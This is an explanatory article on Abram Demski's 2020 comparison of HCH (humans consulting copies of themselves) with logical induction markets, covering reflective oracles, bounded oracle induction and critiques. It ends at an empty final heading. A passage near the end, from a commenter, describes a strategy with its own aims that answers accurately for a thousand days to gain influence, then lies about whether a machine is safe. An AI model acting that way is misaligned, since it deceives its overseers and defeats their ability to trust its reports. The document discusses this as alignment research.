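# Abram Demski's 2020 comparison of HCH with logical induction

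## The two ideals: HCH and logical induction

"Relating HCH and Logical Induction" is a short, informal 2020 post by Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of how to make AI systems do what people want. The post compares two idealised reasoners. HCH is a person who can hand any part of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same. A logical inductor is a betting market in mathematical statements whose prices improve the longer it runs. Both are attempts to say exactly what it would mean for a reasoner with limited time to think better, rather than practical designs.

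Demski credits the ideas to "Sam, Tsvi, and Scott" and does not claim that any of them endorses the full analogy. These are almost certainly Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Scott Garrabrant. MIRI's *Our Team* lists all three as research colleagues of Demski who have worked on logical uncertainty, and Benson-Tilsen and Garrabrant co-wrote the paper that introduced logical induction. MIRI's *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020) describes the post in one line as a discussion of amplification in the context of reflective oracles. Amplification is any procedure that turns a reasoner into a more capable one. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

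### A person consulting copies of themselves

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which first appeared in January 2016, defines it through an imaginary person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano said that HCH had plenty of problems but was the best known way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude after far more thought than one person can manage.

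Such a process might never produce an answer, because if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, so does every copy. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, described a strategy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers whatever is easy enough and splits the rest into simpler questions. If asked to prove a conjecture, Hugh might see that it would follow from three lemmas and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three smaller ones, and so on until some copy gets a lemma it can prove directly, and the proofs are passed back up. The method is wasteful, since different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times, but it ends. Christiano conceded that where questions do not get simpler like this, the definition fails to pick out a single HCH. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating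 it. A machine that always gave that answer would also satisfy the definition, and Christiano thought someone would have to do the work of ruling out such cases.

A budget can make the process finite. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research non-profit Ought, gives each worker fifteen minutes and the whole process a fixed number of calls to workers. It treats HCH as the limiting case where that number has no bound.

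Suppose instead that each human has one hour and ten subquestions, and that the tree stops three levels below the top. One person works on the original question, ten people on that person's subquestions, a hundred on theirs, and a thousand at the bottom answer without help. The total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 human-hours, about seven months of full-time work, and nobody in the tree has thought for more than an hour. (The person at the top can use the answers within that hour only if they arrive instantly. With real workers, as Ought points out, one has to stop the clock during each wait, or pass the half-finished work and its notes to somebody new.)

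Each further level multiplies the bottom row by ten. cousin_it asked what ten levels could do if each person had a day and ten queries, which comes to about 1.1 billion human-days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this could take them roughly from no calculus to general relativity, provided the workers could also pass around pointers to large bodies of data, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus.

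The disagreement is about factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into small subquestions and handling those mostly independently. A mathematician who spends 1,111 hours on a problem remembers in the second week what went wrong in the first. In the tree, information passes from one hour to another only through questions and answers. Long multiplication splits up well, since 351 × 5,019 is 300 × 5,019 plus 51 × 5,019, but it is much less clear that learning a new field does.

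### Training towards HCH

Nobody can build HCH, because it requires an unlimited supply of perfect imitations of a person. Iterated amplification is a proposal for training a machine-learning model to approximate it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a human H works with several copies of a model X. H receives a question, asks the copies a series of subquestions, and composes an answer from the replies. X then trains on these answers, learning to produce directly what H and the copies produced together. The first step is called amplification and the second distillation, so the method is also known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

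At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only to copy the answers H can give alone. H can then use X's help to answer questions that split in one step into those easier ones, and X learns these answers too. The range of questions widens with each round. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H, although its internal computation need not resemble the team's division of labour.

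Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written program split the questions instead of a human, so Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, as factored cognition requires.

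Iterated amplification is the training procedure one would actually run, but it needs a separate ideal to define what perfect training would produce. Programs that teach themselves Go use a similar loop, and the rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such external test, because what counts as a good answer depends only on how the human chooses subquestions and combines the replies.

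HCH is the ideal that imitative amplification aims at. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering questions with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). If this succeeded completely, M would equal Amp(M) on every question. M would then answer as the human would with access to M, which is how HCH defines Hugh's machine. This is a fixed point because the procedure would leave M unchanged. With HCH as the target, we can ask separately whether it is worth aiming at and whether training would reach it.

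Christiano was cautious on the second question. For a given prediction algorithm P, he defined a realisable variant, HCHᴾ, as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. By definition, HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction began from a difficulty in probability theory. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every truth of arithmetic, it implies this claim if the claim is true. In that case, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

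This assumption is called logical omniscience. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, observe that the dominant theories of rational choice also assume an agent can perform every relevant computation, which no real reasoner can do. Someone may accept all the axioms of arithmetic and still have no idea about a distant digit of π, because the axioms have endless consequences and each takes time to work out. Thinking alone can reduce this uncertainty, unlike uncertainty about a hidden coin. This leaves the question of what a reasoner should believe about a statement before having had time to settle it.

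The answer in *Logical Induction* is a market. Every statement in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the market posts a price for every share. These prices represent the reasoner's probabilities that day, so a price of 75 cents means 75% confidence.

The first is a deductive process, which gradually settles statements. It is formally a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should raise the prices of theorems well before their proofs appear.

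The other ingredient is the trader, a program that takes the day and all prices up to and including that day's, and outputs how many shares of which statements to buy or sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could exploit a sentence that amounts to "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above, which would profit at any price. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does nothing, and the market can post that price.

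On this account, a market has bad beliefs when a trader can make unlimited profit from it while risking only a finite sum. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only a finite sum before the proof appears. After that, each purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so the total profit grows without limit.

In general, let W be any assignment of true and false to all statements that respects the simple logical connectives and makes everything in Dₙ true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days n and all such W, never falls below some fixed floor but has no ceiling. The floor stops a trader from winning by taking on unlimited debt. Because W ranges over every assignment not yet ruled out, a trader can profit from inconsistent prices even on statements that no proof will ever settle.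 If the process has established "A or B" but can prove neither, a trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5 on a bundle worth at least $10.

A market meets the logical induction criterion (LIC), and so counts as a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the given deductive process. A trader is efficiently computable if the time its program takes to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The older arguments for probability theory require that no bookmaker be able to make a Dutch book, a series of bets that is sure to win against the reasoner. A reasoner therefore fails this standard whenever a bookmaker knows one more theorem than it does. The LIC rules out only unlimited winnings, and only for traders with limited computing time.

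The criterion sets a standard for the prices but doesn't specify how to produce them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore construct a procedure, the logical induction algorithm (LIA), and prove that it meets the criterion for every deductive process. Very roughly, the LIA lists all the efficient traders and merges their orders into those of one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day. It then finds prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. The LIA is close to useless as software. It wastes resources and has no way to decide which questions are worth working on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. These faults are specific to the LIA and are not arguments against the LIC.

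The paper derives a long list of properties from the criterion alone, including a form of trust in one's own later beliefs. The proofs show that if the prices lacked one of these properties, some efficient trader could exploit the gap. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof exists that its output is always one of these. For each input n, there is a separate statement that the output is 0, 1 or 2. If the price of the nth statement on day n kept dropping noticeably below $1, a trader could buy at each drop, wait for the program to finish, and collect. So a logical inductor must learn to give the nth statement a probability near 1 by day n, however far off that statement's proof is. If the late digits of π really are hard to predict, it also learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7.

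The logical induction criterion applies to any sequence of prices, whoever or whatever posts them, and judges the prices by how they fare against traders as proofs come in. HCH instead starts from a particular person, Hugh, and uses many copies of him, so it reproduces whatever he does with a question, including his value judgments. It doesn't test whether Hugh reasons well, so if Hugh is muddled, HCH is made of muddled people. Demski asks how these two ideals might fit into a single account.

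## How the post models HCH inside logical induction

HCH is circular because Hugh's machine has to predict a person who is using that same machine. Simulation alone can't handle this, because if program A simulates program B and B simulates A, neither finishes. Demski therefore starts from the reflective oracle, which can handle programs that consult it.

### Programs that ask about themselves

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a reflective oracle by how it answers questions. Each question asks whether a given program M returns 1 with probability greater than a given p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

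Without the last rule, no such oracle could exist. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. A definite yes makes the program return 0, so the answer is wrong, and a definite no makes it return 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, the only case where the rules allow a coin toss. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies the rules for all halting programs at once.

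A program can find a probability by asking yes-or-no questions. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the reply, and after ten questions it has the probability to within a thousandth. It can also build up a long answer one bit at a time. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, lists an idea of Christiano's for automating philosophy, in which a person puts questions to themselves through such an oracle. This way of modelling HCH therefore predates the name, which Christiano introduced ten months later.

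Demski considers the reflective oracle too powerful to represent a realistic HCH. Anyone who can ask for the output of any computation, however large, is more or less logically omniscient. The exception is programs that never finish. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to a conjecture and returns 1 if it finds one. If a counterexample exists, the oracle must answer yes. If none exists, the program runs forever and the oracle may answer either way, so a yes doesn't show that a counterexample exists. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that no program can use reflective oracles to tell in general which programs halt. But computing a distant digit of π takes finitely many steps, so the oracle would give the digit at once, which no group of people with an hour each could count on doing.

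### A limit on time

A bounded reflective oracle (BRO) is reliable only about programs that finish within a time limit, much as HCH gives each person an hour. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why this limit needs care. The obvious method is to attach a number n to each question and require a correct answer about any program whose running time is at most some polynomial in n.

This doesn't work, because programs can use the oracle to get more time. Let T be a program that runs for a very long time, and let A(n) simulate the first n steps of T. If T has not finished by then, A(n) asks the oracle what A(2ⁿ) returns, and returns the same. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n steps, so each A(n) stays within its time limit and the oracle has to give its output correctly. Starting from n = 10, the next call simulates 1,024 steps and the one after that 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.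 With enough calls, A(n) can find the output of any program that halts, so the limit achieves nothing.

The remedy is a single limit for the whole chain of calls. A question is again a pair (A, p). Suppose A finishes within the limit and queries the BRO only about programs that stay within the same limit. The BRO must then answer 1 if A returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, or if A doesn't meet these conditions, the BRO may answer at random.

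*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* is a preliminary post, and one commenter thought its argument that such oracles exist was not rigorous. Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved something close to the result it needs. They take a finite set of questions whose programs consult the oracle a limited number of times, and only about questions in the set, and turn it into a game. The oracle's answers come from a Nash equilibrium of that game, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Only finitely many questions matter for resource-limited oracles, because the time limit also caps the length of a question.

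A BRO still gives a program far more power than it would have alone. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* compares this to a long line of people finishing a calculation on a sheet of paper, each doing a little work and passing the sheet on. Each program performs a few steps, writes the unfinished calculation into a question to the oracle, and returns the answer it gets. The calculation has to fit on the sheet, but the line can be as long as needed. Ought's suggestion of handing half-finished work to a new worker relies on the same idea.

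### Translating between HCH and the oracle

Demski treats HCH and BRO computations as interchangeable and gives a translation in each direction. To express HCH as a BRO computation, one writes a program that simulates the human, who consults the oracle only about further simulations of themselves. This translation assumes that a program can simulate the human within the time limit, but makes no assumption about how well the human reasons.

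To run a BRO program inside HCH, the human carries out its steps by hand. Whenever the program calls the oracle about another program, the human asks a copy to work through that program and report the result. This direction makes the strong assumption that the human and every copy can follow instructions for an hour without making a mistake or substituting an opinion.

It is also less exact than it sounds, because a copy reports the result of one run, while the oracle compares a probability with p. Suppose a program guesses a 30-bit password at random from about a billion candidates and returns 1 if the guess works. Asking the oracle whether the chance of success is above one in two billion reveals whether any valid password exists. A copy who runs the program once will almost certainly report 0. To solve the problem, HCH needs another strategy, such as dividing the candidates between two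 copies, who each divide their half the same way, through thirty levels.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a more formal result of this kind. It argues that the plain version of HCH, in which copies exchange only questions and answers, can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. The proof gives the human a strategy to follow, so it shows that HCH has great computational power when the human already knows the right strategy, but leaves open what an actual Hugh would do.

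### A market that consults itself

Demski next imagines having a BRO but not knowing how to use it. One could try many strategies at once, give each some weight, and learn from the results. This approach is bounded oracle induction (BOI), a version of logical induction in which a BRO finds the market's prices.

In BOI, a possible world is a string of ones and zeros that encodes which statements are true. The market and the traders are probability distributions over these strings. Every day each trader stakes one dollar, spread over the worlds according to its distribution T. If the true world is x, the trader gets back T(x)/P(x) dollars, where P is the market's distribution, so it makes money when it gave x a higher probability than the market did.

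Suppose there are only two strategies, weighted equally with $1 each, and one statement, which turns out to be true. One strategy gave it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, so the market price was the average, 0.6. The first strategy gets back 0.9/0.6 = $1.50, a gain of 50 cents. The second gets back 0.3/0.6 = $0.50, a loss of 50 cents. The gain and loss cancel because the price is the weighted average of the strategies' probabilities, which makes the total paid out equal the total staked.

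This is equivalent to ordinary share trading. At 60 cents a share, a dollar buys about 1.67 shares in the statement, which are worth about $1.67 if it is true. A trader that bets its whole dollar on worlds where the statement is true gets the same amount, 1/0.6 dollars.

Demski describes each trader as a strategy for answering questions, but the payoff does not reward honest answers. If the statement had a 90% chance of being true, a dollar on "true" would return $1.50 on average (0.9 × $1.67) and a dollar on "false" only 25 cents. A trader would do best to stake all its money on "true" rather than 90% of it. So it is safer to treat only the market's distribution as beliefs.

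BOI uses the oracle because traders may base their bets on the market's price, which depends on their bets. It makes the market a program that picks a trader at random and gives that trader's answer. A BRO is by definition right about programs of this sort, so its answers are already prices consistent with the traders' bets.

### How the market learns

According to Demski, the logical induction algorithm then updates the traders' weights. The natural way would be Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the trader's payoff. In the example, this would change the weights from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. If a similar question came up the next day and both strategies gave the same answers as before, the market's price would be 0.75.

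The published algorithm works differently because it stores no weights. Each day it draws a trader from a fixed distribution that favours short programs, and a budget that is $1 with probability one half, $2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Each strategy therefore has many copies with different budgets. Before using a copy's trade, the algorithm uses the oracle to check whether the copy might overspend. A copy fails this check if, on any past day and in any world not yet ruled out, its losses exceeded its budget minus $1, since it could lose another dollar today. The algorithm then replaces the copy's trade with the market's own distribution, which gains and loses nothing.

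In the example, suppose a proof settles the statement the same day. The 0.3 strategy has lost 50 cents, so its $1 copies, which make up half its weight, drop out. A copy that only repeats the market's price has no influence on it, and among the remaining copies the 0.9 strategy now has twice the weight of the 0.3 strategy. The next day's price would be 0.7, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.75. Roughly, a strategy's influence halves with each dollar it loses. Demski's summary describes the effect correctly but not the mechanism.

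*Oracle Induction Proofs* shows that the budgets are enough to protect the market. If any trader within the time limit could exploit the market, a copy of that trader with some finite budget could too, and so could the supertrader that combines all the copies. But the supertrader can never win more than a fixed sum, because the market's distribution is almost identical to the supertrader's. A separate analysis of running times confirms that the oracle has to answer the algorithm's questions correctly.

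The proof covers traders that stake one dollar a day, but the logical induction criterion sets no daily limit. Demski's remark that the procedure satisfies the criterion therefore goes beyond the proof. Almost all the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues used to derive the properties of logical inductors also work under the daily limit. The exceptions concern a market's conditional probabilities and its freedom from bias when it gets regular feedback. BOI inherits all of these properties if traders that work under the limit also exist for these two cases, which is a conjecture. A second conjecture is that some efficient trader without the daily limit can exploit some BOI market. If this is true, a BOI market could have all the properties and still fail the criterion. Neither conjecture appears to have been settled.

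### One market day

On any single day, a BOI market answers each question with access to its own answers to other questions, as HCH does. The market changes from one day to the next because some strategies lose money and influence. HCH has no equivalent change, since every copy is the same Hugh with the same habits.

This is the basis of Demski's central claim, that HCH is a "freeze-frame" of logical induction. The whole tree of recursive calls counts as "one cognitive moment", or a single market day. The tree of 1,111 people with an hour each is one such moment, and adding levels would only make that moment larger.

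The comparison works best if Hugh's strategy is the only trader in the market. Demski writes that traders can consult the market "in addition to many other computations", but the published algorithm lets them query the oracle only about the market's current or earlier prices, and it discards the trade of any trader that queries anything else. A trader therefore can't pass a subquestion to a copy of itself, as Hugh does. It has to query the market, which combines the answers of all the strategies. If there is only one trader, the market's answer is nearly the same as that trader's, so the arrangement resembles HCH.

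A commenter on Demski's post doubted that traders could consult the market because, as they understood it, a BRO has access only to programs that use smaller BROs. This would be a serious problem, because traders need the current price. A BOI trader names a statement, possibly at random, rather than writing out a whole distribution, and the algorithm conditions the market's distribution on that statement. To turn a market price of 0.6 into an answer of 0.9, the trader has to name the statement with probability 0.75 and name nothing otherwise, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. It can't calculate that probability without access to the market price.

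The published definition resolves the objection because it allows calls to programs under the same time limit, not just a smaller one. The market takes longer to run than any trader in it, but the oracle's limit is long enough to run both.

The objection does hold against Demski's own description, in which a BRO also limits the total size of the call tree. If Hugh has a hundred calls to share out, every copy he consults must have fewer than a hundred. Similarly, a trader inside a market with a hundred calls could consult only a smaller market, whose prices might be different. The published BRO has no such limit, so it resembles a version of HCH in which everyone has an hour but the tree can grow indefinitely.

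### More than one HCH

Such a tree need not have a single answer. Christiano had conceded that several different machines may fit the definition of HCH, including cousin_it's brainwashing example. In the comments on Christiano's definition, cousin_it also described an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof.

An oracle does not remove this problem. If Hugh always defers to his copies on some question, the rules allow both an oracle that answers yes and one that answers no. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, and many games have several equilibria. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all players know. This makes the players' expectations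 consistent, but the definition does not favour a sensible fixed point over a strange one.

Demski returned to this worry in a comment on *Learning Normativity*, agreeing that a naive infinite HCH might be malign because it could be any "weird fixed point". Demski proposed giving every question a recursion budget, or having the tree stop growing with some probability, and added that these finite versions are also closer to what careful training by iterated amplification would produce.

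A recursion budget leaves HCH only one possible result, because copies with no calls left have to answer alone, and their answers determine the answers of those above them, up to the top. But the budget also means that each copy consults a smaller HCH, so the commenter's objection applies again. Each day of BOI requires the market to consult itself, which it could not do under the same rule.

Random stopping keeps everyone on the same level. The tree is sure to be finite if one random draw ends all of it. If each call has its own chance of stopping, that chance may have to be very high to guarantee a finite tree. With ten subquestions per person, it must be at least 90%, because otherwise each person puts more than one other person to work on average, and the tree may grow forever.

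BOI already contains something similar. With a small probability, 1/16 on the first day, the market returns a random string instead of using its traders. This keeps every world's probability above zero, and it also determines the price when every trader defers to the market. On the first day, a statement's price P would then satisfy P = 1/16 × 1/2 + 15/16 × P, and the only solution is P = 1/2.

More than one price can be consistent. Suppose the only strategy is to treat as certain whichever answer has the higher market price. Prices of 1/32 and 31/32 are then both consistent, and the oracle may select either. The proof that nobody can exploit the market holds in both cases, because strategies that keep losing money on a bad choice lose influence on later days. HCH cannot correct a bad choice this way because it has no later days.

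## What HCH lacks by this comparison, and the replies

### The same person every time

HCH has no later days, so it also cannot learn from its mistakes. Suppose somebody asks it how long a building project will take. Hugh splits the project into parts, asks copies of himself to estimate each part, and adds up the answers. The total is too low because Hugh never allows for delays between the parts. A person who made this mistake on many projects would probably start adding a margin, but HCH would keep making it because every question starts a new tree of the same Hugh, and no copy remembers the earlier trees.

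Demski's main complaint is that HCH amplifies a fixed person at a fixed moment, who therefore never learns better ways of answering. In BOI, a strategy that always failed to account for the delays would lose money and then influence. The difference would hardly matter if Hugh already knew the best way to approach every question, but Demski thinks "being the human in HCH is hard". Nobody automatically knows how to use many copies of themselves on every question, and people can get better at it.

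### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor also has a reason to trust its own improvement, and Demski knows of no similar result for HCH. The reason comes from two theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues. Let φₙ be a statement that an efficient program picks for day n, and let m be a later day, such as 2n. Pₙ stands for the market's prices on day n and Eₙ for its expectations that day. The theorem called "no expected net update" is:

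Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. If today's price is 0.6, the market's expectation of the later price is also about 0.6. A large change could still be likely, for example if the market gives equal chances to later prices of 0.95 and 0.25, which average 0.6.

If it did, a trader could profit. Suppose the price is 60 cents and the market expects it to be 70 cents on day m. The trader buys a share for 60 cents and, for 70 cents, sells a contract that will pay whatever the price turns out to be on day m. On that day, the trader sells the share for exactly what the contract costs to settle, and keeps 10 cents. (The market can supply a close substitute for this contract: a tenth of a share in each of the statements "the price will be above 0", "above 10 cents", "above 20 cents" and so on.)

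The self-trust theorem is about what the market would believe today if it learned something about its later price. In rough form, it is:

Eₙ[φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p] ≳ p

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". For example, with p = 0.9, if the market now gives the statement a probability of 0.6, that probability would rise to at least about 0.9 given the information that the market's later price will exceed 0.9. The later price is treated like the opinion of a better-informed expert, so a high price is evidence that the statement is true.

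Paradoxical statements need an exception. One example is "my price on day m will be below 0.5". If the price on day m is 0.5 or more, the statement is false, so a market with this information should give it a probability near zero. The exact theorem allows for such cases by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one. A logical inductor gives the paradoxical statement a very low probability conditional on its later price being exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 conditional only on that price being extremely close to 0.5.

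These theorems hold in the long run and don't give a day from which the trust is justified. They also concern the inductor's beliefs about its own later beliefs, so an inductor can trust its later prices completely even if those prices have nothing to do with what people value.

Self-trust alone is also a weak requirement. A reasoner that knows its own beliefs and never changes them meets both conditions, since its later price is always today's price. The theorems have more content for a logical inductor, because the criterion also forces its prices to improve as proofs arrive. For HCH, the useful question is whether Hugh has reason to trust a tree of his copies, or whether a three-level tree has reason to trust a four-level one, and no theorem covers either case.

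### The climb to HCH

Demski's third point is that HCH, being a fixed point, is an end state, so it has no series of states in which each could have reason to trust the next.

One can still approach HCH in steps, starting with a helper that only returns blank answers. A human with this helper is effectively working alone. The next step is a human who can consult humans working alone, and the step after that is a human who can consult humans of that second kind. Christiano describes this in *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) and argues that, under some simple assumptions, the series converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH.

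But a series can converge without improving at each step. Suppose Hugh alone answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time. If he splits it into ten parts, a copy answers each part correctly 95% of the time. If he needs all ten answers and the errors are independent, he succeeds only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Hugh would do better not to split this question, but he has to know that splitting it makes him less accurate.

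One successful step also doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed. Chris_Leong, a commenter on Christiano's post, observed that amplifying a worse policy may give better results than amplifying a better one. For example, a brilliant worker who ignores instructions may give better answers alone than a dull worker who follows them exactly, but a team of the dull workers might do better than a team of the brilliant ones.

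Amplification might also stop improving policies at too low a level. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction. It divides all policies into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the higher group. A possible example is writing a very good textbook on general relativity with copies of a person who each have one day and have never learned calculus. They would have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly, though perhaps none of them would understand it. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

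Demski hoped for an argument that would justify trusting the climb to HCH under plausible assumptions, but did not offer one. The post also suggests that logical induction could begin once the climb reaches HCH. Each market day in BOI already consults itself as HCH does, so the logical induction criterion offers a theory of how to improve from there.

### No standard for the human

HCH has no standard of rationality by which to check the human it relies on, whereas logical induction has its criterion.

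Christiano acknowledged HCH's dependence on the human when he defined it. He hoped that practical versions would match the human's enlightened judgment, "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise". He also thought that a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined a neural network that chooses somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to directly produce the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds of computation, then run it for another 200 and repeat. If the original network stops improving after a while, this procedure does too, because it gets no outside feedback on its moves. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if what is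 being amplified could become very smart in the limit, and he doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected even people with little time each to eventually converge on good enough answers. This is a claim about people that doesn't follow from the definition of HCH, and he hoped to test it by experiment.

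### What HCH can do with a stranger

An advantage of HCH over logical induction is that it needs only black-box access to a person. Defining Hugh's HCH requires knowing only what Hugh would answer to any question, given any replies from his copies. It doesn't require knowing how he thinks or writing down his values.

This matters for safety as well as convenience. An exact imitation of a decent person is equally decent, whereas a system trained to win that person's approval may learn to manipulate them. Yudkowsky, otherwise a severe critic, called exact imitation the most interesting idea in the proposal, but he considered it very hard to achieve. Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible and did not intend to rely on it.

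How a logical-induction market will improve depends on which strategies are in it and how much influence each has, not just on its current answers. In the earlier example, two strategies gave a statement probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, which produced a market price of 0.6. A market with a single strategy that gives 0.6 has the same price. If the statement proves true and a similar one comes up the next day, BOI raises the first market's price to 0.7 and leaves the second's at 0.6.

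A person has no ready-made list of strategies and budgets, and Demski admits to not knowing how to define a person's amplification in terms of BOI or the logical induction criterion. Demski wants a definition that uses information about a person to specify an amplified version of them, and that does more than simulate the person thinking for longer. So HCH gives a definite answer, though perhaps a bad one, to "What would Hugh say after much more thought?" Logical induction gives an account of good thinking, but nobody knows how to apply it to Hugh.

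### Deliberation against trial and error

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that HCH represents getting better predictions through deliberation, while logical induction represents getting them through trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimises for the logical induction criterion, which may not be what anyone wants. With deliberation, the original person's preferences at least shape the result, but the reader added, "who knows if it works".

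The commenter also warned that strategies with aims of their own would generally take over a trial-and-error process. Such a strategy could answer accurately for a thousand days to gain influence, then give a false answer about whether a machine is safe. In BOI, the lie costs it at most the dollar it staked that day, while the damage outside the market could be enormous. The strategy eventually loses its influence if it keeps lying, but the criterion allows any finite number of such lies first.

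Demski accepted that the logical induction algorithm works by trial and error and is "pretty unhelpful" as a design, but defended the logical induction criterion as a theory of rational deliberation because it defines what it means to revise beliefs well over time. Demski also doubted that there is a sharp line between deliberation and trial and error, since applying Bayes' rule to several hypotheses is a kind of trial and error that anyone deliberating carefully would want to use.

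The commenter had allowed that a strong enough deliberator might suppress the competition among its parts. Demski replied that the criterion lets one prove a version of this. The proof limits how much any efficient trader can win from the market, but not how much harm one wrong answer can do, so the warning still applies to anyone who would build a system this way. The warning applies much less to using the criterion only to judge whether another reasoner, such as a person, is deliberating well.

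### Could HCH examine its own methods?

Demski returned to HCH's inability to learn in November 2020, in the comments on *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda for systems that learn standards of correct behaviour from feedback that is never fully reliable. Demski wrote that if people noticed systematic flaws in how HCH reasons, "we would not be able to systematically correct them".

Another commenter replied that HCH can do this if each human has enough time, the tree is deep enough, and natural language can express whatever reasoning the task requires. For any claim, HCH could ask itself how to weigh evidence correctly, how plausible the claim was initially, and how well it predicted all the data so far. HCH would have to repeat this work for every question, but that inefficiency doesn't count against an ideal with unlimited copies. The commenter added that they might be confused or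 sloppy about this.

The strongest reply to the charge that HCH can't learn is that it could learn while answering a single question. Demski's own translation between HCH and oracle programs supports this reply, because if copies can carry out any BRO program by hand, they can carry out BOI. In principle, one tree could simulate a market over thousands of days, let bad strategies lose influence, and answer using those that remain. HCH would forget everything before the next question, but it could repeat the process.

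The reply works only if Hugh thinks to examine his methods before any learning has taken place. In the building example, a copy could look up how earlier estimates turned out and report that they were a third too low. But Hugh has to ask for this, and the records have to be available, because he can't work them out by thinking. The copy who reviews the method also has to notice what the copy who used it missed. Both are Hugh, so if he has a blind spot about delays, all the reviewers may share it, however many there are.

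Handing the work to a learning procedure that no copy understands is also risky. Yudkowsky argued that good people carrying out a computation cannot make its results good if none of them understands what it does. Christiano agreed that if well-meaning agents end up running a harmful optimisation process, "we're back to square one". A market run by hand inside HCH could contain the same malicious strategies as any other market.

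Demski's position also assumes that the flaws survive Hugh's attempts to examine himself, and some would not. Anyone who noticed the missing delays could add a reminder to the question, and Hugh could pass it to every copy. But this corrects only one flaw, which an outsider has already found. Systematic correction would need a method for finding flaws and withdrawing mistaken reminders, and HCH has such a method only if Hugh already has one. The complaint that HCH can't learn is therefore largely the complaint that it assumes a competent human, and a Hugh who is good at improving his own methods would answer much of both.

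### Demski's two proposals

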